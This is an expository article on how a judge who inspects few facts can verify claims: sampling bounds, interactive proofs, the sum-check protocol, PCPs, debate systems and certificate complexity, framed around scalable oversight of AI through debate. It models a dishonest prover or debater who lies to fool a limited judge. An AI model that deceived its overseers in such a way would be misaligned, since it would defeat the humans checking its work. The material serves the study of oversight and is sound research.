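# What a judge who inspects only a few facts can verify: query limits on proofs and debates

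## What it means to verify a claim by inspecting few facts

Verification with limited inspection is the problem of deciding whether a claim about a very large body of facts is true when the judge can look at only a few of them. Usually the judge has help from someone who has looked at many more facts but may be lying. Theoretical computer scientists began studying this problem in the 1980s through interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted party tries to convince a weak one that a statement is true. Researchers who want humans to supervise AI systems now face a version of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a law or a contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, and only human judgement can settle whether it is. But having experts read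 the whole document each time the model needs a training signal would be too expensive.

The *judge*, called the "verifier" in technical papers, must decide whether the claim is true. The *input* is the body of facts, written as n entries. A *query* is the judge's inspection of one entry. A *prover* tries to convince the judge and may lie, and two provers who argue opposite sides are called *debaters*. The *transcript* is everything the provers write.

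### An archive of a million invoices

Suppose an archive holds 1,000,000 invoices, each either genuine or forged. Opening an invoice settles its status beyond doubt, but it takes an expert's time, so the judge wants to open few. Consider four claims about the archive:

- All the invoices are genuine.
- Two thirds are genuine, so most are.
- A bare majority is genuine, say 500,001 of them.
- The number of genuine invoices is odd.

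A judge without a helper who wants certainty that all the invoices are genuine has to open every one, because the only forgery may be the last. Allowing her to err with probability 1/3 reduces the number she must open by at most half. Suppose she opens q of the n invoices and accepts an archive with no forgeries with probability at least 2/3. If a forgery then replaces one invoice at random, she sees no difference unless she opens it, so she still accepts with probability at least 2/3 × (1 − q/n). To bring that down to 1/3, she has to open at least n/2 invoices, which is 500,000 in an archive of a million.

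A bare majority is about as hard to verify. In *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, Goldreich (2016) compares two random archives, one with exactly half its invoices genuine and one with one more genuine invoice. Replacing a randomly chosen forged invoice in the first archive with a genuine one produces the second. A judge who never opens that invoice cannot tell the archives apart, and if she opens q of the n invoices, she reaches it with probability q/n. A thousand openings therefore give her an edge of at most a tenth of a percentage point over guessing. If she opens fewer than a third of the invoices, she errs more than a third of the time on some archive.

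A judge cannot verify that the count is odd by inspecting only some of the invoices. Even after the judge has opened 999,999 of them, the answer depends on the last one. If a coin toss had decided the status of each invoice, a judge who skipped just one could do no better than guess.

These are special cases of a rule for exact claims that depend only on how many invoices are genuine. *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2000) surveys the two facts behind it. First, unless such a claim is always true or always false, some archive contains at least 500,001 invoices that would each reverse the answer if changed alone. Second, a judge who errs at most a third of the time must open each of those invoices with probability at least 1/3, or she would miss the reversal too often. She must therefore open at least 166,667 invoices in that archive on average, however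 she picks them.

### Estimating instead of counting

The two-thirds claim escapes because nobody needs the exact count. It would take 166,667 further forgeries to destroy the majority, and a random sample will notice a difference of that size. The judge opens m invoices at random and uses the share of genuine ones among them as her estimate. Goldreich, in *A Sample of Samplers*, shows that

m = ln(2/δ) / (2g²)

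openings are enough, where g is the error she tolerates in the estimate and δ is the chance of missing by more than that. To tell an archive that is two thirds genuine from one that is at most half genuine, she can draw the line midway, at 7/12, and ask for an estimate good to within 1/12. With a 5% chance of error, that takes 266 openings.

Checking the two-thirds figure itself takes more openings. For g = 0.02, or two percentage points, 1/g² is 2,500, and the formula gives 2,240 openings if the judge accepts one chance in three of being wrong and 4,612 if she accepts one in twenty. These numbers don't depend on the size of the archive, so she would open no more invoices from an archive of a billion than from an archive of a million. Greater precision requires many more openings. If she accepts one chance in twenty of being wrong, she needs 18,445 for g = 0.01 and more than 1.8 million for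 g = 0.001, so at that precision she may as well open every invoice in an archive of a million.

The judge cannot do much better by choosing her samples cleverly. Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994), in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, proved that the number of samples must grow in proportion to 1/g², even if she chooses each one based on what the earlier ones showed. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, prove a version of the same bound with an argument that shows where the square comes from. If two archives have shares of genuine invoices that are both near one half and differ by about g, opening an invoice in either archive is like tossing a nearly fair coin, and the two coins differ in bias by only about g. Each toss gives information of order g² about which coin is in use, so the judge needs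 about 1/g² tosses to tell the archives apart.

The judge can also relax the exact claims. She can ask only to tell archives where the claim is true from archives where it is *far from true*, meaning that at least a fixed fraction of the invoices would have to change to make it true. She gives up any guarantee about the cases in between. Property testing uses this standard, as do proofs of proximity, which add a prover. Suppose that either all the invoices are genuine or at least 2% are forged. In the second case, each random opening finds a forgery with probability at least 0.02, so 149 openings miss them all less than 5% of the time. The number of openings needed grows like 1/g instead of 1/g², because finding one bad item is easier than measuring how many there are. To check the relaxed majority claim, the judge estimates a proportion. Goldreich points out that relaxing the odd-count claim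 leaves nothing to test, because every archive is at most one invoice away from an odd count and so is never far from satisfying the claim.

### When a judge may trust the outcome

When a prover is involved, the judge needs two guarantees. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, an honest prover who follows the protocol gets her to accept with high probability. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false (or far from true, under the softer standard), no prover can get her to accept except with low probability. Couteau and colleagues set these probabilities at 2/3 and 1/3, the usual convention. The judge can reduce her chance of error by repeating the procedure with fresh random choices and going with the majority verdict. Her chance of error then falls exponentially with the number of repetitions.

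With a single prover, completeness only has to hold when the prover follows the protocol, while soundness has to hold against every strategy a dishonest prover might use. With two debaters, in the definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, both guarantees have to hold against anything the opponent does. An honest debater must be likely to win whether arguing for a true claim or against a false one.

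### Three costs

Provers can greatly reduce the number of facts a judge must inspect, but their help requires other work. An analysis should therefore measure three quantities separately: the number of facts the judge inspects, the number of bits she reads from the provers' messages, and the amount of work the honest prover must do.

Suppose, for the two-thirds claim, that an archivist who has opened every invoice gives the judge a ledger with one line per invoice, each marked genuine or forged. The judge counts the marks, then opens invoices at random and compares them with their lines. If the share in the ledger is wrong by two percentage points or more, at least 20,000 lines must be false, and 149 openings will expose at least one of them with probability 95%. Alone, she needed 4,612 openings for the same precision. But the ledger requires her to read a million marks and the archivist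 to open a million invoices. It saves her a great deal of work if opening an invoice takes an hour of an expert's time and a computer can tally the marks, but it would add far more work than it saved if each line were an argument that a human had to read.

The helper can also end up doing almost all the work. Suppose exactly one of a million invoices is forged, and an honest helper wants to show that the all-genuine claim is false. He names the forged invoice, which takes 20 bits (2²⁰ is a little over a million), and the judge needs to open only that one. But the helper has to find it first, and if he has no better method than opening invoices one at a time, that takes half a million openings on average.

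Published results measure different quantities. Couteau and colleagues separately count the judge's queries, the honest prover's queries and the bits exchanged. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues track the running times of the provers and the judge, and the number of times the judge consults human judgement. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count facts and message bits together, and they warn that the full transcript may be much longer than the part the judge reads. So "few queries" can mean few consultations of an expert in one paper and few bits read from a very long document in another.

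### Why a liar is worse than a careless clerk

All these guarantees are worst-case, meaning they must hold for every archive. This is probably too pessimistic for an everyday audit. Few real archives are as evenly split as 500,001 genuine invoices out of a million, and a judge who knew that the genuine share of hers was far from half could stop after inspecting a few hundred invoices. The worst-case assumption is useful when someone with an interest in the outcome has shaped the archive or the help the judge receives.

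Two ledgers each list a million invoices as genuine or forged, and each has 1% of its lines wrong. A careless clerk wrote one, making errors at random, and a liar wrote the other, choosing where to put his. If half the invoices are forged, the clerk's 10,000 errors mostly cancel and shift the total count of forgeries by only about 100, while the liar makes all his errors in the same direction and shifts it by 10,000. If only one invoice is forged, the clerk's errors have a 1% chance of hiding it. The liar can always hide it with a single false line, and a judge who checks 149 random invoices has only a 149 in a million chance of noticing. Asking the liar again doesn't help, because he can repeat the lie as often as the judge asks, whereas a second clerk would probably not repeat the first one's error.

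The judge is protected because the prover cannot predict what she will inspect and because she can check some answers against the archive itself. Couteau and colleagues allow the cheating prover unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the input, but he cannot foresee her coin tosses. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity (2023)* explicitly makes a similar assumption, that the prover does not know which items the judge inspects. If the archivist knew the 149 invoice numbers before he wrote his ledger, he could get those lines right and lie in all the others. A judge without a helper must also be unpredictable. If she always opens the same 400,000 invoices, a forger who knows this can forge the other 600,000, and she will see only genuine ones. Goldreich proves that a judge who uses no randomness must open at least half the archive even to tell an archive where most invoices are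 genuine from one where none are.

Some protocols also require the judge to assume that the liar's computing power is limited. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, distinguish soundness against a liar with unlimited computing power from soundness against one limited to polynomial time, meaning that the liar's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The weaker guarantee no longer holds if the liar has more computing power than the judge assumed.

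### Who is helping

What a judge can verify therefore depends largely on who helps her, and theorists study four settings. A judge with no helper must make the number of queries worked out above. A judge with one untrusted prover can get information from it, but nobody else is there to contradict the prover, so she has to catch any false claims through her own spot checks.

In the remaining two settings, a pair of debaters compete, an arrangement Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed for AI safety in 2018. The judge can hope that one debater will expose the other's lies. Chen and colleagues object that this requires the debaters to have the right incentives and equal abilities, and one of them to be truthful.

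The two debate settings differ in how much the debaters can compute. Unbounded debaters can compute anything, so an honest one finds any flaw in the opponent's case. Bounded debaters have limited computing time, as real AI systems do, so an honest one may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 definition limits only the honest debater, who must win within polynomial time against an unbounded opponent.

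## 1985 to 1995: proofs and debates that can be checked by reading a few bits

A judge reads an ordinary mathematical proof from beginning to end. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof of this kind that is fairly short and quick to check. In 1985 Babai, and separately Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, introduced interactive proofs, in which the judge can toss coins and question the prover (Gutoski 2005, *Short Quantum Games*).

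*Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 1994) gives an example of what the judge gains. A prover claims that two networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. Nobody knows a short written proof that works for every such pair. But the judge can secretly pick one of the networks at random, shuffle its labels, and ask the prover which one she started from. If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they are the same network under different labels, he cannot tell which one she picked and has a one-half chance of being right. If she repeats the test 20 times, a prover whose claim is false has less than one chance in a million of answering correctly every time.

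The judge's coin flips are essential, because a prover who could predict her questions could write down the whole conversation in advance, and the judge would then be reading an ordinary proof.

For five years nobody knew how much a judge could verify this way. In 1990, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed a technique called arithmetisation, and Shamir used it to prove that IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, equals PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE includes many questions about who wins a two-player game under perfect play. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that it is much larger than NP.

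### Testing a polynomial at a random point

Arithmetisation turns a logical formula into a polynomial. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The polynomial agrees with the formula whenever the variables are 0 or 1, but the judge can also evaluate it at 7 or 20, where the formula has no meaning. To keep the numbers small, she works in a finite field, for example by using only remainders after division by the prime 101.

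This helps because a nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots, which is the starting point of Katz's *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications*. Two different polynomials of degree d therefore agree on at most d points. When d is small and the field is large, they differ almost everywhere, whereas two long lists of truth values may differ in a single place that the judge will probably miss.

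The sum-check protocol uses this fact to verify a count. Take the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃)", which becomes

g = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₁ + x₁x₃).

Four of the eight ways to set the variables make it true, so g adds up to 4 over all eight. Suppose a liar claims that the total is 5. The judge could easily check all eight cases, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ cases, so she proceeds one variable at a time.

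She first asks for the polynomial in x₁ that results from adding up g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃. The true one is 2 + x₁ − x₁². Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 2, which add up to 4. The liar needs values that add up to 5, so he has to send something else, say 2 + 2x₁ − x₁². The judge picks a random point, 7, and asks him to defend the value of his polynomial there. His gives 68 and the true one gives 61 (all numbers are remainders after division by 101). He is now committed to a false claim about a smaller sum, with x₁ fixed at 7 and only x₂ and x₃ still open. The next two rounds repeat the step:

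| Round | True polynomial | Liar's polynomial | Random point | True value | Liar's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + x₁ − x₁² | 2 + 2x₁ − x₁² | 7 | 61 | 68 |
| 2 | 66 + 30x₂ | 66 + 37x₂ | 20 | 60 | 99 |
| 3 | 72 + 17x₃ | 72 + 56x₃ | 50 | 13 | 44 |

In each round, the liar's polynomial passes the check on its values at 0 and 1. But after the third round, he is committed to the claim that g(7, 20, 50) = 44. The judge computes this value herself, gets 13, and rejects.

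A lying prover escapes detection only if a random point is one where his polynomial agrees with the true one. The judge rejects any polynomial of higher degree than the formula allows, so there are at most two such points in the first round and one in each of the others. The prover's total chance of escaping is at most 4 in 101, and the judge can make it as small as she likes by using a larger field. With n variables, she goes through n rounds and evaluates g only once, but the straightforward way for the prover to compute his messages is to add up all 2ⁿ cases.

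A count of zero shows that a formula has no solution, a fact that researchers believe has no short written proof in general. To reach all of PSPACE, Shamir had to handle statements of the form "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ ...". Products replace "for every", and extra steps keep the degree from doubling at each variable.

### Spreading one error over the whole proof

In an interactive proof, the judge still reads every message. With a *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, the prover writes one long proof and the judge reads only a few randomly chosen bits of it.

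Checking a few random places in an ordinary proof works badly. Suppose a prover claims that a map with m borders can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match, and writes down a colouring. If the claim is false, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides, but there may be only one. A judge who checks one random border then finds it with probability 1/m. Arora and Barak, in *Computational Complexity*, point out that the standard way of translating computations into logical formulas has the same weakness, because a dishonest prover can satisfy almost all the clauses of a formula that has no solution. In 1988 Papadimitriou and Yannakakis doubted that any general translation could avoid this weakness, because they saw computation as "inherently unstable".

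Four years later Arora and Safra, and then Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy, proved the PCP theorem. For every problem in NP, proofs can be written so that a judge who tosses O(log n) coins (at most a fixed multiple of log n) and reads a constant number of bits always accepts a correct proof of a true claim, and rejects any proof of a false claim with probability at least 1/2. The limit on coins keeps the proof short, because a judge who tosses r coins and reads q bits can look at only q × 2ʳ different places, which is a polynomial number when r is O(log n).

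The solution is to write the proof in an error-correcting code. The simplest to follow is the Hadamard code, which replaces a string of n bits with a table of 2ⁿ bits. The table has one entry for every subset of the n positions, and the entry is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones in that subset. The string 101 becomes 01011010, and the string 100 becomes 00001111. The strings differ in one place out of three, but their tables differ in four out of eight, because half of all subsets contain the position that changed. The tables of any two different strings differ in exactly half their entries. The same sensitivity to a single bit that made the odd-count claim so hard to verify helps the judge here.

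### The linearity test

A liar's Hadamard table may not be genuine, so the judge needs a way to check it. In 1990, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld found a test that reads only three bits. For two subsets x and y, let x + y be the subset of positions that belong to exactly one of them. In a genuine table, the entries for x and y add up to the entry for x + y, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The judge picks x and y at random, reads the three entries, and rejects if they don't add up.

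A table with a handful of wrong entries will nearly always pass, so the judge cannot conclude that the table is perfect. But Katz, in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, proves that if at least a fraction ε of the entries would have to change to make the table genuine, she rejects with probability at least ε. The proof is short. For each string S, let c(S) be the share of entries on which the liar's table agrees with the genuine table for S, minus the share on which it disagrees. Fourier analysis gives two facts about these numbers: their squares add up to 1, and the judge accepts with probability

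1/2 + 1/2 × Σ c(S)³.

Since the squares add up to 1, the sum of the cubes is at most the largest c(S). If the nearest genuine table differs in a fraction ε of entries, the largest c(S) is 1 − 2ε, so the judge accepts with probability at most 1 − ε.

This leaves a few wrong entries, possibly including the one she needs later, so she never reads an entry directly. To learn the entry for x, she picks a random subset r, reads the entries for r and r + x, and adds them. Each of these two entries is at a uniformly random place in the table, so if a fraction δ of the table is wrong, her answer is wrong with probability at most 2δ for every x.

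### A proof checked with eleven bits

These two tools are enough for a complete proof system. Katz starts from a formula whose clauses each contain three variables, and turns it into equations. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", for instance, holds exactly when (1 − x₁)x₂(1 − x₃) = 0. Extra variables that stand for products of pairs reduce every equation to degree two. The prover claims to know a solution a = (a₁, ..., aₙ) to all m equations, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and he writes the Hadamard table for the n² products aᵢaⱼ. The judge then makes three tests:

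1. She runs the linearity test on the table, which takes three bits. If the table passes, it is probably close to the genuine table for some string of n² bits bᵢⱼ.
2. She checks that these bits really are the products of a single solution. Each aᵢ should be the same as bᵢᵢ, since 0 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1. She picks two random sets of variables, adds up the aᵢ in each set, multiplies the two sums, and compares the result with the sum of the bᵢⱼ for i in one set and j in the other. If even one bᵢⱼ is wrong, the two sides differ with probability at least 1/4. She needs three values from the table and reads two bits for each, so this takes six bits.
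3. She checks that the solution satisfies the equations. She picks a random subset of them and adds them together. If the solution violates just one equation out of a million, it violates the combined equation with probability 1/2. The combined equation is again a sum of products aᵢaⱼ, so its value is a single entry of the table, which she recovers from two bits.

Unlike the random border check, the third test has a good chance of catching a single bad equation among m, because that one equation makes half of all possible sums of equations bad, however large m is.

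The judge has now read eleven bits of the proof. Katz shows that she rejects a false claim with probability at least 1/48, and does not try to improve the constants. If she repeats the tests 143 times, she reads 1,573 bits and accepts a false claim less than 5% of the time. The number of bits she reads stays the same however many equations there are, though she still has to do some computing on the equations themselves.

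This proof is very long because, for n variables, its table has 2 to the power n² entries. With only 20 variables that is 2⁴⁰⁰, far more than anyone could write down. The 1992 proof of the PCP theorem reduces the length to a polynomial by encoding most of the proof with low-degree polynomials, which need much less space, and using the Hadamard system only on very small pieces.

Arora and Barak note that three bits are enough. The prover writes a solution to a formula with three variables in each clause, and the judge checks one clause at random. The hard part is constructing the formula so that, when the original claim is false, every attempted solution violates at least a constant fraction of the clauses. Håstad later raised this fraction to just under 1/8. It cannot exceed 1/8 for clauses with three distinct variables, because setting the variables by coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the clauses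 on average. With Håstad's version, checking 23 random clauses, or 69 bits, brings a lying prover's chance of passing below 5%. An honest prover who already has an ordinary proof can rewrite it in the new form efficiently, so his own work stays manageable too.

### Two provers who contradict each other

Theorists had a model of debate before they had interactive proofs. In 1981 Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer published their theory of alternation, which describes computers that switch between "there is a choice that works" and "every choice works". Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz describe it in *The Complexity of Debate Checking* as a debate in which a prover and a refuter take turns and a judge reads what they wrote. For a statement like "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ that makes the formula true", one debater chooses x₁ and x₃ to try to make the formula true, and the other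 chooses x₂ to try to make it false. The first debater can force a win exactly when the statement is true. The judge only has to put the chosen values into the formula.

With a polynomial number of turns, such debates decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Drucker recalls in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* that with a fixed number of turns, they reach only a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that begins with NP and lies inside PSPACE. He also points out that Shamir's interactive proofs are debates in which one side plays random moves. So a judge who can read the whole transcript can decide no more problems when the opponent plays skillfully than when the opponent plays at random.

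The judge can decide more if she questions the debaters separately and neither hears what the other is asked. Gutoski calls this a refereed game. Feige and Kilian showed that refereed games can decide every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time, and an algorithm by Koller and Megiddo implies that they can decide no others. EXP contains PSPACE, and most researchers think it is larger. If the judge may ask only one round of questions, refereed games can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

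A second debater also helps when the judge has little time to read. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagine a busy voter who catches only a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They proved that with the right debate format, a judge who tosses O(log n) coins and reads a constant number of bits can decide every problem in PSPACE. Under the same limits, a judge checking a single written proof can decide only the problems in NP.

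The PCP theorem alone doesn't give this result, because a debate has two authors. One debater can misquote the other or ignore his last move, and a judge who reads only a few moves probably won't notice. Condon and colleagues deal with this by first reducing the number of rounds the judge reads and then the number of bits.

In the first stage, each debater writes down in every round all his replies so far, arranged as a tree: if you choose this, I choose that. At the end the judge reads the last tree from each side. The two trees have exactly one line of play in common. If it covers all n variables, she puts the values into the formula and knows who won. A debater who is going to lose can therefore only stall, so that the common line never gets to the end. In that case the judge picks an earlier round at random, reads it and the round before it, and checks that both trees are parts of their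 authors' final trees and that the debater whose turn it was answered the latest challenge. A debater defending a false claim can pass this check only in rounds where the common line grows, which happens at most n − 1 times. If there are g rounds, he fools the judge with probability at most

2(n − 1)/(g − 3).

For 100 variables and 4,003 rounds, this is just under 5%, and the judge reads at most four rounds. An honest debater defending a true claim always wins.

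Four rounds may still contain a lot of text. In the second stage, the debaters write their moves in an error-correcting code, and the debater arguing for the claim adds a final message. It contains his copies of his opponent's moves, and PCPs showing that the judge would have ruled for him if she had read the rounds in full. If he miscopies a move, the code ensures that his copy differs from the original in a constant fraction of positions, so the judge has a fair chance of noticing when she compares a random bit. If the opponent encodes a move incorrectly, the final message can prove that instead.

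The debaters in these theorems have unlimited computing power, and the format makes them repeat themselves a lot. Drucker estimates that the 1995 approach makes the debate at least cubically longer, even with modern PCPs. He gives a construction in which the debate's length is nearly proportional to the size of the circuit that would judge the ordinary debate.

### What the judge gets for free

All these theorems let the judge read the entire input without counting it toward her query limit. In the definition that Arora and Barak use, she receives the input outright, and only her queries to the proof count. Condon and colleagues likewise count only bits of the debate. This is reasonable when the input is a formula that a computer can read in a moment, but less so when it is an archive of a million invoices.

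With the sum-check protocol, a judge can read very little from the prover and still have to inspect every fact. Suppose she wants to verify the exact number of genuine invoices among about a million. She can number them with 20 binary digits and treat "genuine" as a function of 20 variables. A polynomial of degree one in each variable equals this function wherever the variables are 0 or 1. The prover can defend his count in 20 short rounds, over a field with more than a million elements, and send only a few thousand bits in all. But at the end the judge has to know the polynomial's value at a random point. That value is a weighted sum over all the invoices, and at almost every point none of the weights is zero, so she has to open every invoice to know it. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 measure, which counts both facts and message bits, the protocol would not reduce her work here.

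The other assumption is that someone has written out in full the rule that decides whether the claim is true. In the sum-check example, the judge caught the liar by computing g(7, 20, 50), which she could do because she had the formula. A lawyer who decides whether a contract is fair has no written formula to apply. She can give an opinion on a contract that contains a certain clause, which corresponds to 1, and on one that doesn't, which corresponds to 0, but no contract corresponds to 7. This encoding therefore can't be used for a rule that exists only as an oracle that answers questions about actual cases.

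## 1989 to 2016: how much one untrusted witness saves on an exact claim

Query complexity, a separate branch of the theory, counts only the facts the judge inspects. Every invoice she opens adds to the count, but she can otherwise read and compute as much as she likes.

Suppose the archivist again hands the judge a ledger of the million invoices. She knows the rule that turns a complete list into a conclusion, such as "most are genuine", so she only has to check that the ledger is right where it affects the conclusion. Aaronson, in *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, points out that a prover can send nothing more useful than such a ledger, because the judge could work out any further argument from it herself. Raz and colleagues had already observed that questioning the prover, for any number of rounds, doesn't change the required number of openings.

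### Facts that settle the claim

A *certificate* is a set of facts that settles a claim whatever the other facts are. One forged invoice is a certificate that the claim "all n invoices are genuine" is false, but a certificate that it is true must contain all n. If the claim is that a majority of a million invoices are genuine, 500,001 genuine invoices prove it and 500,000 forged ones refute it. Each possible archive has a smallest certificate, and the *certificate complexity* of the claim is the size of the largest of these.

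A prover who knows the archive can point to a certificate, and a judge who opens everything in it is certain of the answer. Let C₁ be the largest number of openings this takes when the claim is true, and C₀ the largest number when it is false. Blum and Impagliazzo, Hartmanis and Hemachandra, and Tardos independently proved that a judge with no helper can reach certainty with at most C₀ × C₁ openings. *Determinism vs. Nondeterminism in Multiparty Communication Complexity* (Dolev and Feder, 1992) describes the method. The judge picks any possible certificate for "true" that agrees with what she has seen so far and opens all its invoices. If they match, she is done. Otherwise, she picks another.

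This works because every certificate for "true" must conflict with every certificate for "false" on some invoice. Otherwise, a single archive could contain both. So in each round she opens at least one new invoice from every certificate for "false" that is still possible. After C₀ rounds, she has opened every invoice in any such certificate. The claim is false if one is still possible and true otherwise.

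Buhrman and de Wolf give an example where the limit is exact. The archive is divided into 1,000 folders of 1,000 invoices each, and the claim is that every folder contains at least one genuine invoice. A prover can prove the claim by pointing to one genuine invoice in each folder, or disprove it by pointing to a folder that contains only forgeries. Either way, the judge opens 1,000 invoices. Without the prover, a judge who wants certainty may have to open all 1,000,000.

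### Separate ways of being wrong

Nisan found a lower limit on the size of certificates in 1989 while studying how fast parallel computers can work, and published it in *CREW PRAMs and decision trees* (1991). A set of lines in the ledger is a *sensitive block* if the conclusion reverses when all those lines are wrong and the others are right. The *block sensitivity* of a claim is the largest number of non-overlapping sensitive blocks that one ledger can contain. A certificate must include a line from each of these blocks, because every line in an unchecked block could be wrong, which would reverse the conclusion.

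Nisan also proved that certificate complexity is at most the square of block sensitivity. His proof starts with as many non-overlapping blocks as possible, each trimmed until no smaller part of it would reverse the conclusion. The lines in these blocks form a certificate, because any change outside them that reversed the conclusion would contain one more non-overlapping block. If every line in a trimmed block is wrong, correcting any one of them changes the conclusion back, so each line is a sensitive block by itself in that altered archive. The number of blocks and the number of lines in each are therefore both at most the block sensitivity.

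### Checking at random

A judge who can tolerate a small risk of error may need far fewer openings than a certificate contains. Aaronson defined *randomised certificate complexity* as the expected number of openings she needs for the worst ledger. She must always accept a correct ledger, and must reject with probability at least 1/2 if the ledger leads to the wrong conclusion. If the ledger has errors but its conclusion is right, she may accept or reject it.

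In one of his examples, applied to the archive, the claim is that fewer than 1,000 invoices are genuine, and the ledger lists none as genuine. A certificate must include 999,001 forged invoices, because if 1,000 were left unopened, they could all be genuine. But if the claim is false, at least 1,000 lines of the ledger are wrong, so each random check finds an error with probability at least 1/1,000, and 2,995 checks find one with probability at least 95%.

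Checking a certificate can even require more openings than working without a helper. *Near-Optimal Separations of Certificate Complexity from Randomized and Quantum Query Complexity* (Ambainis, Iraids and Kokainis, 2026) constructs claims whose certificates need on the order of n² openings, while a judge who works alone and tolerates some error needs only on the order of n. Up to constant factors, this is the largest possible gap for claims that have a definite answer for every archive.

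### Fractional block sensitivity

Block sensitivity can understate how much checking a claim needs, even with only three invoices. Suppose a ledger lists all three as genuine, and the claim is that most are. The claim is false if any two lines are wrong. Any two of these pairs overlap, so the block sensitivity at this ledger is 1, but a certificate needs 2 invoices. If two lines are wrong, a judge who opens one invoice at random catches the error with probability 2/3, which is what the probability would be if the block sensitivity were 3/2.

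Tal (2012), in *Properties and Applications of Boolean Function Composition*, and Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, independently arrived at that number by counting fractions of blocks. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B. The *fractional block sensitivity* at a given ledger is the answer to this linear program:

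maximise Σ_B w_B, where w_B ≥ 0 and, for every invoice i, Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1.

This quantity is the largest total weight that can be spread over the sets of errors that would reverse the conclusion, provided that the sets containing any one invoice have a combined weight of at most 1. With three invoices, each pair gets weight 1/2, and the total is 3/2. If every weight had to be 0 or 1, the sets with weight 1 could not overlap, and the maximum would be Nisan's block sensitivity.

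Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual puts a weight tᵢ on each invoice:

minimise Σᵢ tᵢ, where tᵢ ≥ 0 and, for every sensitive block B, Σ_{i in B} tᵢ ≥ 1.

The aim is to put as little total weight as possible on the invoices while giving at least 1 unit to every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion. If each weight had to be 0 or 1, the invoices with weight 1 would form a certificate.

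No solution of the first program can exceed a solution of the dual, since

Σ_B w_B ≤ Σ_B w_B Σ_{i in B} tᵢ = Σᵢ tᵢ Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ Σᵢ tᵢ.

The duality theorem of linear programming implies that the best values are equal. Their common value, ρ, lies between block sensitivity and certificate size at every ledger. Gilmer and colleagues describe a rule on six bits for which block sensitivity is 4, ρ is 4.5 and certificate size is 5 at every ledger.

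The dual solution also gives the judge a sampling plan. She opens invoice i with probability

pᵢ = tᵢ / ρ.

If the ledger's conclusion is false, its wrong lines form a sensitive block. That block has dual weight at least 1, so each check finds a wrong line with probability at least 1/ρ. After m independent checks, the false conclusion goes undetected with probability at most (1 − 1/ρ)ᵐ.

The probabilities can be very uneven. For the claim about folders, a ledger might list a single genuine invoice in one folder and only genuine invoices in the other 999. The dual puts weight 1 on the lone invoice and 1/1,000 on each of the others, so ρ is 1,000 and the judge opens the lone invoice with probability 1/1,000. If she instead chose evenly among all the invoices listed as genuine, she would open it with probability 1/999,001, even though a liar would need to falsify only that line.

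Tal showed, as did Gilmer and colleagues, that ρ at the worst ledger equals Aaronson's measure up to a constant factor. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (Kayal, Laplante and colleagues, 2026) added several more measures that match it to within a constant factor. The dual weights are also important in *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), which concerns how well ordinary computers can imitate quantum ones.

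Gilmer and colleagues found the largest possible gap between a certificate and random checks by using an error-correcting code. The code consists of 2^(n/50) random patterns of genuine and forged invoices. With high probability, any two of them differ in at least 1% of places. The claim is that the archive matches none of them. When n is large, a certificate needs at least n/100 openings, because with fewer the archive could still match some pattern. But every pattern, with at most one exception, differs from the ledger in at least 0.5% of places, so ρ is at most around 200, however large the archive is.

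### The four claims about the archive

For the claim "all genuine", a single wrong line reverses the conclusion. Giving weight 1 to every one-line block satisfies the first program, and giving weight 1 to every invoice satisfies the dual. Both weightings total n, so ρ = n. The same weights work for the odd-count claim, whatever the ledger lists.

For a majority, suppose the ledger lists g invoices as genuine, and at least k of those lines must be wrong for the majority to disappear. If the ledger also lists some genuine invoices as forged, even more of its "genuine" lines must be wrong. Every sensitive block therefore contains at least k invoices listed as genuine. Giving each invoice listed as genuine a weight of 1/k satisfies the dual, with total g/k. Equal weights on all blocks of exactly k such invoices reach the same total in the first program, so ρ = g/k.

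| Claim | Invoices listed as genuine | Smallest certificate | ρ | Checks that catch a false conclusion 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are genuine | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 950,000 |
| An odd number are genuine | any odd number | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 950,000 |
| Most are genuine | 666,667 | 500,001 | just under 4 | 11 |
| Most are genuine | 500,001 | 500,001 | 500,001 | 475,001 |

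(In the rows with a large ρ, the judge avoids opening the same invoice twice.)

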